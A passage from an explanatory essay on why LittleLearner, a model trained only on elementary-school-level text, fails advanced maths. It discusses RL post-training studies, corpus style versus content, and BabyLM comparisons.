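LittleLearner may fail a problem meant for older pupils because it can't combine steps it has learned, or because it has never met a concept the problem requires. For example, a baker charges a fixed delivery fee plus a price per box, and ten boxes cost 37 euros while 18 cost 61. The Common Core treats finding the fee as a pair of equations with two unknowns, a Grade 8 topic, but a Grade 5 pupil has already learned every step needed to solve it without algebra. Eight more boxes cost 24 euros more, so a box costs 3 euros, ten boxes cost 30, and the fee is 7. A model that fails this problem may only have failed to combine these steps, whereas one that can't calculate 2⁻³ may never have met a negative exponent.

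The scores for advanced problems mix these two kinds of failure. Qu proposes separating them by giving LittleLearner the steps of a solution one at a time to see which ones it can carry out. One could also train it on a few hundred worked solutions to Grade 8 problems and then repeat the reinforcement learning. If it improved much more than before, the earlier failure would have been due to a lack of successes to build on.

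Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also give direct evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model does. They trained a model from scratch on the rules of an artificial language, where each step replaces one string of letters with another, and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long for the space the model had. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it reliably solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

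The model found shortcuts that combined steps. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", for example, the model learned to turn "bae" into "a" in one step instead of two. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps, but the model built them from rules it already knew, so they are a new procedure rather than new basic knowledge. The shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion about reinforcement learning to the amount of training they tested.

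Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the conditions under which such gains occur. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length did not increase the number that the models could solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could sometimes solve, also improved their performance on longer ones. For LittleLearner, most problems that are beyond its training material but that it can sometimes solve are probably in Grades 6 and 7.

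In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining text that used a second kind of story setting. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning did not extend the models' skill to the new setting, but 1% was enough, even though the examples were all very simple. A leak of 0.09%, spread over many topics, may therefore be too small for reinforcement learning to build on. The comparison is loose, because the experiment used much smaller models and an artificial corpus.

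### Simple content or simple language

The filters select for style as well as content, so LittleLearner differs from its twin in more than advanced knowledge. Among the K–5 test passages, those the filters removed had a median length of 205 words and averaged 21.7 words per sentence, compared with 115 and 13.3 for those they kept. LittleLearner's training data therefore contains fewer long explanations than ordinary K–5 material would, which may make the model worse at long solutions.

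One result suggests that the form of a question matters. In Grade 7, LittleLearner did worse on decimal problems written as bare arithmetic than on similar problems told as stories, while its twin did about equally well on both. LittleLearner still trailed the twin on the story problems, so form can explain only part of the gap. How a model reads numbers also affects the comparison. When a pair of 2-billion-parameter models had to read numbers one digit at a time, the twin's score on advanced problems rose from 4.6% to 10.3%, and LittleLearner's only from 1.1% to 1.8%.

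Experiments with much smaller corpora show how strongly the type of text can affect a model's skills. Many of them use BabyLM, a research challenge that limits the amount of text to what a child might encounter, at most about 100 million words. Its corpus mixes speech to children, dialogue, simple encyclopedia articles and other texts, and has no rule excluding advanced ideas. BabyLM is suited to questions such as how much language a model needs to learn grammar, while LittleCurriculum is suited to studying what a model can do without training on certain subjects. LittleCurriculum has 88 billion tokens, which makes it several hundred times as large, so LittleLearner was trained on far more text than any child reads. The project page describes it as a model that "only knows what a 5th grader knows", but the researchers warn against treating it as a model of a child.

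Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, trained matched models on equal numbers of words from BabyLM and from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The median BabyLM document in their sample has five words, and the median *Britannica* article has 318. The BabyLM models were better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in all 20 comparisons. In 18 of 20, the *Britannica* models were better at tracking objects that move between boxes, which requires following a text over several steps. For the main small model, the average difference on the box test was almost 20 percentage points when trained on 10 million words, but shrank to about five at 37 million.

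These two corpora also differ in subject, so the experiment does not isolate style either. For LittleLearner, researchers could help separate the effects of content and style by training a third model on LittleCurriculum plus advanced lessons rewritten in short sentences and common words, without formulas. If this model did as well as the unfiltered twin in Grade 8, the missing content would explain LittleLearner's failure. If it did no better than LittleLearner, the twin's advantage would probably come from longer texts and mathematical notation.
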